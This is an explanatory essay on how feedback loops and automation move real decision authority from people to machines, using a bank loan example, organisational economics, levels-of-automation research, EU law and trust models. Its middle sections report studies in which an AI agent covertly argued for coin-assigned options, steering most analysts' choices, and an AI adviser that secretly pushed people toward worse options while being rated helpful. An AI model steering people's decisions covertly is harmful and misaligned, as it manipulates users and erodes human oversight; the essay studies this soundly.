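# How feedback loops reallocate decision authority between humans and automated systems

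## What does it mean for the authority to decide to move?

Banks, hospitals, public agencies and software firms use automated systems to recommend decisions, and sometimes to make them. Decision authority is the power to settle what happens in a case, such as whether an applicant gets a loan or a patient gets a scan. When people and automated systems share the work, this authority can pass from one to the other over time, often through a feedback loop, in which the results of decisions change how people and organisations make later ones. Engineers, economists and lawyers have studied parts of this process, mostly separately and in different vocabularies.

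Suppose a computer program at a bank gives every loan applicant a credit score based on the records of earlier borrowers. It recommends approval at 600 points or more and refusal below that. A loan officer sees the score, reads as much of the file as time allows, and decides. Every quarter, the bank's managers look at how past loans turned out.

In one version of the story, the managers notice that borrowers just above 600 default too often, so they raise the cut-off to 620. The recommendation changes for a few dozen applicants a month, but the officer still decides every case. This is tuning, which is feedback that changes how well a party decides but not which party decides.

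In another version, the managers compare errors. The loans that came due this quarter include 40 that the officer granted to people with scores under 550, overriding the program's recommendation. Of these borrowers, 28 repaid and 12 defaulted, so the officer was right more often than the program on these loans. But a default costs this bank eight times what a good loan earns, so the overrides brought in 28 units of profit and lost 96. From the next quarter on, the software refuses everyone under 550 without showing the officer the file. Feedback that changes which party decides, as it does here, is called reallocation.

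Both changes may be good business, but the second is much harder to reverse by the process that produced it. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* that lending algorithms get repayment information only from people who received a loan. Once nobody under 550 receives one, the managers have no new repayments to compare. The officer's judgment may have improved since, or the local economy recovered, but the bank will not find out unless it lends to some people it expects to lose money on.

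### Formal and real authority

Even at the first desk, where the officer decides everything, she may not control much. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over the outcome. In their everyday example, a company's shareholders have limited control over the board, the board may be controlled by the top executives, and the executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

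Their model explains why a superior would do this willingly. A superior and a subordinate have to choose one project out of several that look identical from the outside, and for each of them at least one project would be a disaster. Both can put effort into finding out what the projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If she succeeds, she picks her own favourite, worth *B* to her, whatever he proposes. If she fails, she can pick blind and risk the disaster, or do nothing and get zero, or sign his proposal. His favourite project gives her *αB* on average, where *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how well his interests match hers. That is more than zero, so she signs. Before the cost of her own effort, her expected payoff is

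*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

The second term covers the cases in which the superior has the right to decide but the subordinate has control. She gives up control completely in these cases partly because of how Aghion and Tirole set up the payoffs. They note that a superior who fears one particular loss-making project can withhold approval until the subordinate shows that he is proposing a different one.

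Finding out for herself is worth (1 − *αe*)*B* to the superior. Suppose the officer is the superior, the score is the subordinate, and the best decision on a file is worth £500 to the bank. When *αe* is 0.6, studying the file herself is worth £200. If the bank improves the score until *αe* reaches 0.9, studying it is worth £50. If the time it takes costs £100, a sensible officer reads every file before the improvement and none after it. The bank has only made the score more accurate, but the officer's reasonable response has moved the decisions to the score. So nobody can tell from the technical change alone whether it will tune a system or reallocate authority within it.

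In the model, the subordinate also gains control when the superior has too many activities to look into any of them properly, has too little time before the decision is due, or shares her position with other superiors who must all agree before anyone intervenes. Aghion and Tirole also show that control affects how much each party investigates. When the superior gives up the formal right to decide, the subordinate investigates more and she investigates less, so she knows less about the decisions she might later want back.

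One intermediate arrangement is what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. The subordinate acts without asking, and the superior can reverse him afterwards, but she does so only when the stakes outweigh the trouble of reversing him. A bank has a similar arrangement if it lets software refuse applicants with low scores but allows a manager to reopen their files. The manager's remaining authority depends heavily on how much trouble it is to reopen a file.

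Unlike a subordinate in the model, a credit score does not need to be motivated, so the part of the theory about motivating the agent mostly does not apply. A subordinate in the model who has learned nothing admits it and recommends doing nothing, but scoring software typically produces a number for every applicant, including those who resemble nobody in its records. The loan officer cannot tell from the number which applicants those are, so relying on it without reviewing the application is riskier than approving a subordinate's recommendation unread in the model.

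### Dividing the work between people and machines

Engineers and psychologists came to the problem earlier, and from the side of design. They ask about function allocation, the division of tasks and decisions between people and machines. The field usually dates itself from a report that ten psychologists wrote for the US Air Navigation Development Board, Fitts (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, named after its editor, Paul Fitts. It contains a list of 11 statements about who does what better. People, the psychologists thought, were better at:

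- detecting faint light and sound
- perceiving patterns
- improvising
- storing large amounts of information for years and recalling the relevant part
- reasoning inductively
- exercising judgment

Machines were better at:

- responding fast and with great force
- repetitive routine work
- holding information briefly and then erasing it
- deduction and computation
- doing many things at once

Taken literally, the list tells a designer to give each function to whichever party performs it better, though the report adds that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". The loan desk shows why that caveat was needed. Deriving a general rule from thousands of repayment records, as the score does, is inductive reasoning, which according to the report nobody had built into a machine in 1951. The managers at the second desk in effect ask Fitts's question again every three months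 and act on the answer. Under this rule, work will keep moving as long as one of the performers keeps improving.

The 1951 report also contains a warning that later practice has often ignored. It describes four possible roles for people in air traffic control, ranging from none to primary control with the help of good displays and computers. The psychologists were most doubtful about automatic control with a human monitor, because people who watch a machine for long periods grow bored and inattentive, and they cannot take over sensibly in an emergency unless they have been following the situation. They recommended that machines should monitor people.

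In the 1970s the question shifted from which functions to automate to how far to automate them. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles, set out ten levels of automation. At level one the person does the whole job. At levels two to four the computer offers options, and by level four it recommends one. At level five it carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level six it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. At level seven it acts first and always tells the person afterwards, at level eight it tells them only if asked, and at level nine only if its own rules call for a report. At level ten the person has no part. The first loan desk is at about level four. After the reallocation, refusals under 550 are at level seven or higher.

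*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) split this single ladder into four, one each for taking in information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. At the loan desk, software might fetch the applicant's records and calculate the score with no human involvement, leave the decision to the officer, then pay out the money automatically.

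The stages reveal a dependence that the ladder hides. An officer who is free to choose at the third stage still depends entirely on what the first two put on her screen. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) makes the same point about research teams that include AI systems: whoever controls which evidence and alternatives come up can shape a decision without having any right to approve it. The paper also treats authority as specific to an action, so one party may have the power to propose, another to approve and a third to stop. Neither the ladder nor the stages can show how people use the rights they are given. An officer at level five who approves everything unread has the same effect on outcomes as an officer at level seven who is only told afterwards.

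A deeper objection is to the idea of dividing work at all. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device independently performing a function that a person formerly carried out. On that definition, the function stays the same and only the performer changes. Dekker and Woods (2002) disagree in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"). They argue that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so a tally of who does what misses its main effects. They want designers to ask how people and machines can get along together. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes the harsher charge that human engineering aimed from the start to make people perform more reliably, like the machines it compared them with.

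De Winter and Dodou (2011) defend the list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, arguing that critics mistake a theory for a design manual. As a theory, it captures the main regularity, that functions go to machines when machines perform them better, and many of the elaborate models that followed have been tested only in laboratories.

These positions conflict less than the tone of the debate suggests. Fitts's list predicts fairly well which way work will move, and Dekker and Woods describe how the move changes the work that remains. Once the software refuses everyone under 550, the officer no longer sees the weakest applicants, so she has less to compare the doubtful ones with. She may also spend her afternoons explaining refusals she did not make. Subtracting 300 files a month from her current job would therefore misstate her future authority.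 Despite this objection, we can still ask who settles a case, because each applicant still either gets the money or does not.

### Reinforcing and correcting feedback

Whether a shift of authority stops or continues depends partly on the kind of feedback behind it. Reinforcing feedback amplifies a change, while correcting feedback, also called balancing or negative feedback, counteracts it. The cut-off at the first desk is part of a correcting loop. When defaults rise above target, the managers raise the cut-off, and defaults fall. A reinforcing loop at the same desk might start with a busy month, when the officer signs more recommendations unread. She gets to know fewer files well and makes worse overrides. She then does worse in the quarterly comparison, and the managers let more files bypass her.

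Pagan and colleagues argue that a reinforcing loop can be stable and a correcting loop unstable. Reinforcing feedback is certain to cause instability only in linear systems, where effects stay proportional to causes, and many real systems saturate. A transfer of loan decisions, for example, has to stop when no files remain to transfer, if it hasn't stopped earlier.

Correcting feedback can overshoot. Suppose each extra point on the cut-off lowers the default rate by 0.1 percentage points. Each quarter, the managers raise the cut-off by *k* points for every percentage point by which defaults exceed the target, and lower it by *k* points for every percentage point by which they fall short. Each adjustment then multiplies the gap between the default rate and its target by 1 − 0.1*k*. If *k* is 5, the gap halves every quarter. If *k* is 25, the multiplier is −1.5, so a rate 2 percentage points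 too high becomes 3 too low, then 4.5 too high, and the swings keep growing.

A procedure can also correct one thing while reinforcing another. The error comparison at the second desk corrects losses, since it takes decisions away from whoever loses the bank more money. But it reinforces the shift in authority away from the officer, because she can no longer prove the managers wrong on files that bypass her. Anyone told that a feedback process is self-correcting should therefore ask what it corrects.

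The comparison may also be unfair, because a lending decision can change the outcome that managers later use to judge it. Pagan and colleagues give the example of a lender that charges a higher interest rate to people it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. If the bank does this to low scorers, the officer's overrides will make her judgment look worse than it is.

### Measuring who decides

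A measure of real authority should not depend on job titles or rule books. One workable measure is how often the outcome changes when one party's view is reversed and everything else stays the same. Here, the software's view is the recommendation on the screen, and the officer's view is what she concludes from the file, not what she signs. Reversing her signature would change every outcome at the first desk, but that would only show that she has formal authority.

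Suppose 1,000 loan applications arrive in a month, 300 of them with scores under 550. The officer has time to study 250 files and spends it mostly on the hard ones, so 150 of the 250 come from the low-scoring group. She follows her own reading of the files she has studied and relies on the software for the other 750, meaning that she acts on its output without deciding independently. Reversing her reading in every case would change 250 outcomes, while reversing the software's recommendation in every case would change 750. She therefore has formal authority over all 1,000 loans but real authority over a quarter of them. The table compares this case with what happens after various changes.

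| Situation at the loan desk | Files the officer may decide | Outcomes that change with her reading | Outcomes that change with the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 250 | 750 |
| Managers raise the cut-off; she studies as many files as before | 1,000 | 250 | 750 |
| Software refuses everyone under 550; she studies only the 100 higher-scoring files she studied before | 700 | 100 | 900 |
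| Software refuses everyone under 550; she spends the saved time on other files | 700 | 250 | 750 |
| No new rule, but she has time to study only 100 files | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

An organisation chart would miss the change in the last row. Nobody has formally taken anything from the officer, but she has lost as much control as if the bank had adopted the automatic refusals and kept the time she saved. The fourth row shows why totals can mislead. Her overall share is back at a quarter, but her share for applicants under 550 has fallen from half to nothing, so authority over those applicants has certainly moved. Any figure for real authority therefore has to be reported with the cases it covers.

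The measure also distinguishes deferring to the software from studying a file and reaching the same conclusion. The override rate, the figure organisations most easily collect, cannot do this. Suppose the officer studies 250 of 1,000 files and overrides the software on 10 of them. A colleague who studied all 1,000 and overrode the software on 10 would have the same override rate, but would have real authority over every loan.

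The officer's and the software's shares of authority need not add up to 100 percent. If the bank lends only when both favour a loan, reversing either opinion blocks an application that both favour, but reversing just one doesn't change the outcome for an application that both reject. The bank also cannot reverse an officer's opinion of a real applicant. It can measure the software's share by adding test files to her queue, some with the recommendation flipped, and counting how often her decision flips too. Her share is harder to estimate, because that requires pairs of files that have the same score but lead her to opposite conclusions.

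Attributing the 900 outcomes to the score is shorthand for saying that people control them through it, beginning with the managers who chose the cut-off.

### Where feedback can act

Feedback can change these numbers in at least four places, including the officer's trust and her skill. Each time the score turns out right, she has a little less reason to open the next file. Her trust can grow beyond what the score's record justifies, as in automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence. If she stops reading low-scoring files, she also gets less practice at judging them. Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that automating a process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them.

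Trust and skill can shift without anyone deciding to change them, but the organisation's rules change by decision, usually in a dated document, as when the managers take away the files under 550. Such rules set the officer's discretion, her room to decide a case on its merits, and can widen or narrow it.

The law tends to change more slowly than the rest. After enough complaints about unexplained refusals, a legislature or court may require the bank to have a person review every one. That returns formal authority to a person for all 300 low-scoring applicants a month. If the reviewer has time to study only 30 of those files and signs the others, the recommendation still determines the outcome for those 270 applicants.

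## When a person still approves, who is deciding?

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin), published by the AI company Anthropic in October 2026, reports a trial that works much like the flipped test files at the loan desk. Fifty professional data analysts worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which is a program that writes and runs code on a user's instructions and discusses the work in ordinary language.

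The analysts received data from a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a subsidised advisory service, in which about 40 percent of the farms had enrolled. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to everyone or discontinue it, and the test was whether it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 percent. The board had not defined productivity, so each analyst had to settle that and three other questions of method, then produce an estimate and recommend what to do. All had passed a test in causal inference, the statistics of separating a programme's effects from what merely happened alongside it.

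For every analyst and every decision, a coin flip determined which of two reasonable options the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to raise each decision when the work reached it and to make the best honest case for the assigned option. It was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide awkward results, and it could change sides if the data clearly contradicted the assigned option. The analysts did not know about the coin flips, and none guessed.

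They sided with the agent 86 percent of the time on the four decisions about method. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 breaks the figure down as follows in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

| Decision | The two options | Analysts who took the agent's side |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally, or farms count by production | 90% |
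| Method of comparison | Changes after enrolment, set against other farms (difference-in-differences), or a direct comparison with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only, or the full membership | 81% |

### Agreement and control

Without the coin, the 86 percent agreement rate would be little evidence that the agent had authority over the choice. Suppose an ordinary agent always recommends difference-in-differences, and 86 of 100 analysts use it. Those 86 may have learned the method on the same courses and would have used it without the agent, in which case the agent has no real authority over the choice. Or they might all have done something else without the agent, in which case it settled all 86 choices.

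A coin flip has no connection with an analyst's training or with the data. If analysts choose differently when the agent leans differently, the lean must be the cause, apart from chance. Let *a* be the share who choose the first option when the agent favours it, and *b* the share who choose it when the agent favours the other. The effect of the lean is *a* − *b*. When the coin splits people evenly, the agreement rate is (*a* + 1 − *b*)/2, so the effect is twice the agreement rate minus one:

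2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72.

Herdağdelen and colleagues report this same figure, 72 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval that 新智元 gives as 60 to 83. If no analyst picked an option to defy the agent, the coin determined 72 of every 100 decisions, and the other 28 would have been the same either way. In half of those 28, the coin happened to match the analyst's own choice, which raises the agreement rate to 86 percent.

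The agent's share of the choices is close to the three-quarters that the software decided at the loan desk. The loan officer never studied the files that the software decided, whereas the analysts spent about an hour discussing a single case with the agent and still left most of the choices to it.

Having an opinion beforehand helped a little. In 38 cases, analysts had stated a preference before the agent took a side. They switched 60 percent of the time when the agent then disagreed with them and 6 percent of the time when it agreed, so the agent's lean still moved these choices by more than 50 percentage points. One analyst read the background material for over 40 minutes and wrote a detailed plan. The agent proposed changing two of its decisions, and the analyst typed "Okay, let use you recomendation". The sample is small, and people who speak up early may be more stubborn, so it is hard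 to say how much would change if agents always asked for the user's view first.

Analysts usually had no stated opinion to defend. The agent gave its view first on 77 percent of decisions, according to the German technology writer Cornelißen in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), and many analysts had probably not formed a view by then. On 39 percent of decisions, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

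### From the method to the recommendation

The agent's lean had a weaker direct effect on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured a roll-out, 54 percent of analysts recommended one, and when it favoured discontinuing the service, 36 percent did. The registered estimate of the difference is 17 points (*p* = 0.069, above the usual threshold of 0.05). With 50 people making one recommendation each, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

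The agent had more influence indirectly. Each choice of method could shift the estimated gain by several percentage points, and the board's threshold was only 3 to 4 percent. If one analyst's four choices lead to an estimate of 6 percent and another's lead to 1 percent, both can honestly follow their estimates to opposite recommendations. Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the four leans on method alone predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common answer. This analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to it in advance, but the result fits how the task worked. Even if a board reserves the last step for a person, it can lose most of its control over the result in the earlier steps.

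Cornelißen points out that the researchers published their plan for the main analysis only after 17 participants had started. This matters much less for an effect of 72 points than for a borderline result, where it would be worrying.

### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, the analysts explained in a questionnaire why they had chosen each option. They could not look back at the conversation, but they remembered most of their decisions correctly. In their explanations, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. When asked whose recommendation it was, 52 percent rated it as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent on all four decisions were about as confident as the rest. They averaged 71, against 73 for the others, on a scale where 0 meant no better than a coin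 flip and 100 meant staking their professional reputation.

The evidence that experts are unaware of the agent's influence is weaker than the headlines suggest. Cornelißen's describes experts following the agent without noticing, and 新智元's describes AI controlling their key decisions. People who found an argument convincing will normally give that argument when asked why they chose a method, without mentioning where they heard it. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along.

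Written justifications are an unreliable way to check who decided. A manager reading the analysts' answers would find reasons, confidence and a sense of ownership, whether or not the analyst had ever resisted the agent. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

### The analysts who worked without AI

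Another 11 analysts chose to do the task without AI, and reviewers graded all 61 reports without knowing which analysts had used it. Six of the 11 had serious flaws in their method or code, compared with 3 of the 50 who used the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. The difference in flaws is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few people. But it may partly reflect which analysts declined the agent, since they were not randomly assigned to work without it.

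If the gap is real, the agent reduced errors and made most of the judgment calls in the same hour. A firm that tracked speed and errors would see only an improvement and have good reason to use the agent more, but it would have no data on who chose how to measure productivity.

Several features of the trial limit how far the 86 percent applies elsewhere. The analysts worked on one task with synthetic data, in a subject most of them did not know. Nearly a third had two years or less of experience in analysis. The researchers had picked decisions where both options were defensible, so an analyst lost little by giving in. They had also told the agent to argue for one side, but an agent without that instruction is still far from neutral. In a separate check, Cornelißen reports, it chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. The trial also did not include a human colleague arguing for an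 option chosen by coin flip, so we cannot tell from it whether people defer to a machine more than to a confident co-worker.

### Automation bias

Psychologists noticed long before AI agents existed that people defer to machines. This automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's recommendation despite contrary information. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it.

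In the classic experiment, run in the late 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional pilots in a flight simulator and gave them a false automated alert with an instruction to shut down an engine. All the pilots who received it shut the engine down. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would only reduce the engine to idle in response to such an alert. Psychologists usually offer three explanations: people avoid mental effort when they can, they think the machine analyses better than they do, and they work less hard on any task they share.

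Expertise offers less protection than one might hope. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a study of 50 professional readers of mammograms in which the six most skilled became worse at finding difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. It also describes an experiment in which estate agents valued property after seeing manipulated asking prices. Their valuations followed those prices as closely as students' did, but the agents mostly denied this, while the students admitted it. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that neither research experience, self-rated expertise, education nor trust in AI reliably reduced the effect of the lean in the October trial. Fifty people are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

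Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, found more resistance. Twenty professionals with varying knowledge of data science took the same hiring test from a company, using the same AI agent and thinking aloud as they worked. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, and finished less as a result.

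These findings are compatible. In the hiring test, the agent's output could be wrong, and experts knew how to look for errors. In the farming task, both options were acceptable, so checking for errors would have given people no reason to object. The farming trial is therefore not strictly a case of automation bias, since no evidence contradicted the agent. Most research on over-reliance counts how often people accept wrong advice or reject right advice. Herdağdelen and colleagues note that this approach needs a correct answer to compare against, but researchers can measure how often the outcome flips without one.

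### Counting decisions in 400,000 coding sessions

A trial with a deliberately introduced bias cannot show who makes the decisions in everyday work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) examines that question using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each session's transcript and listed the meaningful decisions. It separated planning decisions, such as what to build, which approach to take and what counts as finished, from execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. It then attributed each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions.

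This seems to contradict the trial because the two methods measure different things. The four questions about the farms concern which approach to take, so they would count as planning, where the classifier attributes most decisions to users. Suppose the agent proposes measuring yield per hectare and the analyst replies that yield per hectare is fine. A reader of the transcript can credit the decision to the agent, which proposed it, or to the analyst, who approved it. Real authority depends on how the analyst would have answered the opposite proposal, which the transcript cannot show. Counting how often users approve an agent's actions has the same weakness.

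Other influence may leave no trace for a classifier to list, such as when the agent weights every farm equally without mentioning it. The 70 percent figure can also understate users' authority, because a user who has spent years organising a project in a certain way has already settled many of the small choices that an agent appears to make in it. Users' real authority could therefore be higher or lower than 70 percent. The figure also counts decisions one by one, though in the farming task four of them were enough to predict most recommendations.

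Anthropic checked the model's reading against automatic records. More than 90 percent of sessions labelled as writing or changing code did contain code changes. That supports the labels for the type of work, but no automatic record shows who decided what. Anthropic acknowledges that all its classifications depend on a model's reading of the transcript.

The study shows that the amount of work a machine does is a poor guide to who is in charge, because more activity can accompany either more or less human control. Claude took about five actions per instruction from a novice and about twelve per instruction from an expert. Expert sessions were also about twice as likely to end in success that the transcript could confirm. An expert who specifies exactly what a program must do, and how to test it, may delegate an hour of typing but very little authority. But when Claude made over 80 percent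 of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per instruction, compared with about eight when users made over 80 percent of the execution decisions.

### What EU law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, draws a line between human and automated decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or to which the person has explicitly agreed. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

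The rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It clearly applies to a bank where software refuses every applicant who scores under 550. If an officer signs the same refusals unread, the bank can say that a person decided. The EU's data protection authorities anticipated this in 2018. Under their guidelines, a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, but an officer with both may still sign without reading.

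The Court of Justice of the EU went further in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA maintained that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The Court ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the agency could deny having decided anything, and the lender would be unable to explain the score to applicants.

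This comes close to a legal test of real authority, because it depends on what determines the outcome rather than on who signs. The evidence was weaker, because the German court that referred the case had found only that an insufficient score led to refusal in almost all cases. That finding measures how often decisions agreed with the score, not how often the score changed them. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 low scorers. If its officers would have refused 90 of the same people from the file alone, the score accounts for only five refusals. If they would have refused 30, it accounts for 65. A lender that knows hardly anything about an applicant except the score is probably in the second situation, but the Court neither required anyone to find out nor said what counts as "strongly".

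In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. The new text would list the conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed, and would make clear that a contract can require such a decision even if a person could have made it. A separate amendment, which took effect in July 2026, changed the EU's AI Act but did not alter Article 22.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the output, which the article calls automation bias. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The July 2026 amendment postponed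 these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include assessing the creditworthiness of individuals. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as machinery and medical devices, it postponed them to 2 August 2028.

The analysts in the farming trial would have met much of this standard. They had the training and could reject any suggestion, which they sometimes did, but the coin still determined most of their choices. Article 14 secures the formal right to overrule a system and some of the conditions for using that right well, but an organisation can comply without measuring whether outcomes depend on the overseer. Awareness may not help much either, since the pilots in the simulator knew how they should respond to an engine alert.

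For remote biometric identification, such as picking faces out of a crowd, the Act generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This requirement is stricter, but it is unclear how much the second person helps. In experiments with flight crews, having a second crew member did not reduce automation bias.

Both laws would also fail to cover the trial's subject, which was whether a cooperative should keep an advisory service. Article 22 protects individuals from decisions about them, and this decision is not about any individual. The AI Act does not list evaluating such a service as a high-risk use.

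### Following good advice

A reasonable reply is that a person who follows good advice has not given anything up. A judge convinced by a barrister still decides the case. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior who approves a proposal without investigating it is acting in her own interest. The analysts in the trial heard honest arguments for defensible options, and those who used the agent made far fewer serious mistakes. Since their time was limited, accepting the agent's view on a close call and spending the effort elsewhere could be an excellent use of their authority.

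Much of this is right. Measuring real authority does not mean blaming anyone, and every analyst could have behaved sensibly even with a flip rate of 72 points. The figure is not a failure rate, and it does not imply that people should overrule an agent more often just to show that they can.

A judge, though, hears from barristers on both sides. According to Herdağdelen and colleagues, the agent's influence lay in "making the case for only one option", and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the alternative. If the coin had landed the other way, most of the same people would have accepted the opposite argument. They may have weighed the reasons they heard, but those reasons had little to do with which option they accepted.

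Advice is also only as good as the adviser, and people are poor at noticing a bad one. In September 2026 Sabour, Liu and colleagues published an experiment with 233 participants, some of whom consulted an AI adviser that secretly aimed to steer them towards a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that preferences for inferior options rose by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions. In those scenarios, 79 or 87 percent of participants, depending on the version of the adviser, still called it helpful. The agent in the farming trial was honest, but these results suggest that its users' satisfaction would have been weak evidence of its honesty.

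How much this matters depends on what the signature is for. If the cooperative's board wants a competent estimate, an analyst who follows a good agent serves it well. If the board wants an independent check, it may be getting less than it thinks. Suppose it hires three analysts to be safe, and each, working alone, would be equally likely to choose either of two ways to measure productivity. All three would then agree 25 percent of the time. If they use the same agent with the same lean, and each follows it 86 percent of the time, all three will agree about 64 percent of the time. The board would see three experts agreeing, mostly because they used the same agent. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn about such false consensus and suggest that agents give the strongest argument for each side or ask for the user's position first.

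## Do people hand over more as they gain experience?

The analysts in the farming trial spent about an hour with the agent. Someone who works with a system for months sees it succeed and fail, and their trust in it may rise or fall. That trust affects how often they use the system, which affects how much of its work they see. Psychologists studied this loop in simulated factories long before coding agents existed.

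### Trust and self-confidence

Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, ran four experiments in which people operated a simulated pasteurisation plant. They could leave its controllers on automatic or take over by hand, and they rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in controlling the plant themselves. Lee and thesis supervisor Neville Moray concluded that operators tend to automate when their trust exceeds their self-confidence. A statistical model using the two ratings and each person's general leaning towards manual or automatic control accounted for 61 to 87 percent of the variation in how much people used the three automatic controllers.

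One consequence is that a controller can gain work without getting any better. It is enough for the operators to lose confidence in themselves.

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, turned this pattern into a model that runs step by step. An operator starts with a belief *B* about how capable the automation is. While she can see it perform, her belief moves part of the way towards its true capability *C*:

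*B*ₙ = *B*ₙ₋₁ + (*C*ₙ₋₁ − *B*ₙ₋₁)/*b*₁

The number *b*₁ expresses how poorly the display conveys performance. At 1 she sees everything, and at 100 she barely notices a gradual change. While she cannot see the automation perform, her belief drifts back towards her first impression, *B*₀, at a speed that depends on another number, *b*₀:

*B*ₙ = *B*ₙ₋₁ + (*B*₀ − *B*ₙ₋₁)/*b*₀

Trust, *T*, follows belief with a delay, plus some random noise. The smaller *s* is, the longer the delay:

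*T*ₙ = (1 − *s*)*T*ₙ₋₁ + *sB*ₙ + noise

The operator's self-confidence, *S*, follows equations of the same form, with her own capability in place of the machine's. Her preference for automation is *P* = *T* − *S*. She switches the automation on when *P* rises above a margin *θ* and off when it falls below −*θ*. Between those values, she leaves the automation as it is.

Whether people hand over more with experience depends largely on when they can see the automation perform. Gao and Lee point out that air traffic controllers can watch how a radar is working even when they don't accept its information. But people can find out how well a photocopier sorts pages only by letting it sort some. Many systems that carry out decisions are like the photocopier, so people learn how well these systems work mainly by relying on them.

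### Two operators with the same controller

Suppose Ana and Ben run identical plants with the same automatic controller, whose true capability is 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both know they can run the plant by hand at 0.70, so their self-confidence stays at 0.70. The controller is on when they start, and they can see how it performs only while it is on. The switching margin is 0.05. The example omits noise and sets *b*₁ to 2 and *s* to 0.5, the values Gao and Lee used for the clearer of their two interfaces. The operators differ only in their initial belief and trust, which are both 0.66 for Ana and 0.64 for Ben.

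| Period | Ana's belief | Ana's trust | Ana's trust minus self-confidence | Ben's trust | Ben's trust minus self-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.660 | 0.660 | −0.040 | 0.640 | −0.060 |
| 1 | 0.730 | 0.695 | −0.005 | 0.640 | −0.060 |
| 2 | 0.765 | 0.730 | +0.030 | 0.640 | −0.060 |
| 3 | 0.783 | 0.756 | +0.056 | 0.640 | −0.060 |
| 4 | 0.791 | 0.774 | +0.074 | 0.640 | −0.060 |

Ben's trust in the controller is 0.06 below his self-confidence, so he switches it off at once. He would need trust above 0.75 to switch it back on, but while it is off he sees nothing that could change his mind. Ana's trust is only 0.04 below her self-confidence, so she leaves the controller on long enough to discover that it is good. She ends up using it all the time and Ben never does, though it would outperform them both. If a display showed Ben how the controller would have performed, his trust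 would pass 0.75 in the fourth period and he would switch it back on.

The same trap can keep a machine in charge. Suppose Ana's true capability by hand is 0.90, but she believes it is 0.70. She will leave the controller on and, because she never runs the plant herself, never find out that she is better at it.

So the model does not predict that people hand over more decisions as they gain experience. People who can see how well both they and the machine perform will tend to choose whichever performs better. People who can't may stick with the choice they made on first impressions, unless chance or a manager makes them try the alternative.

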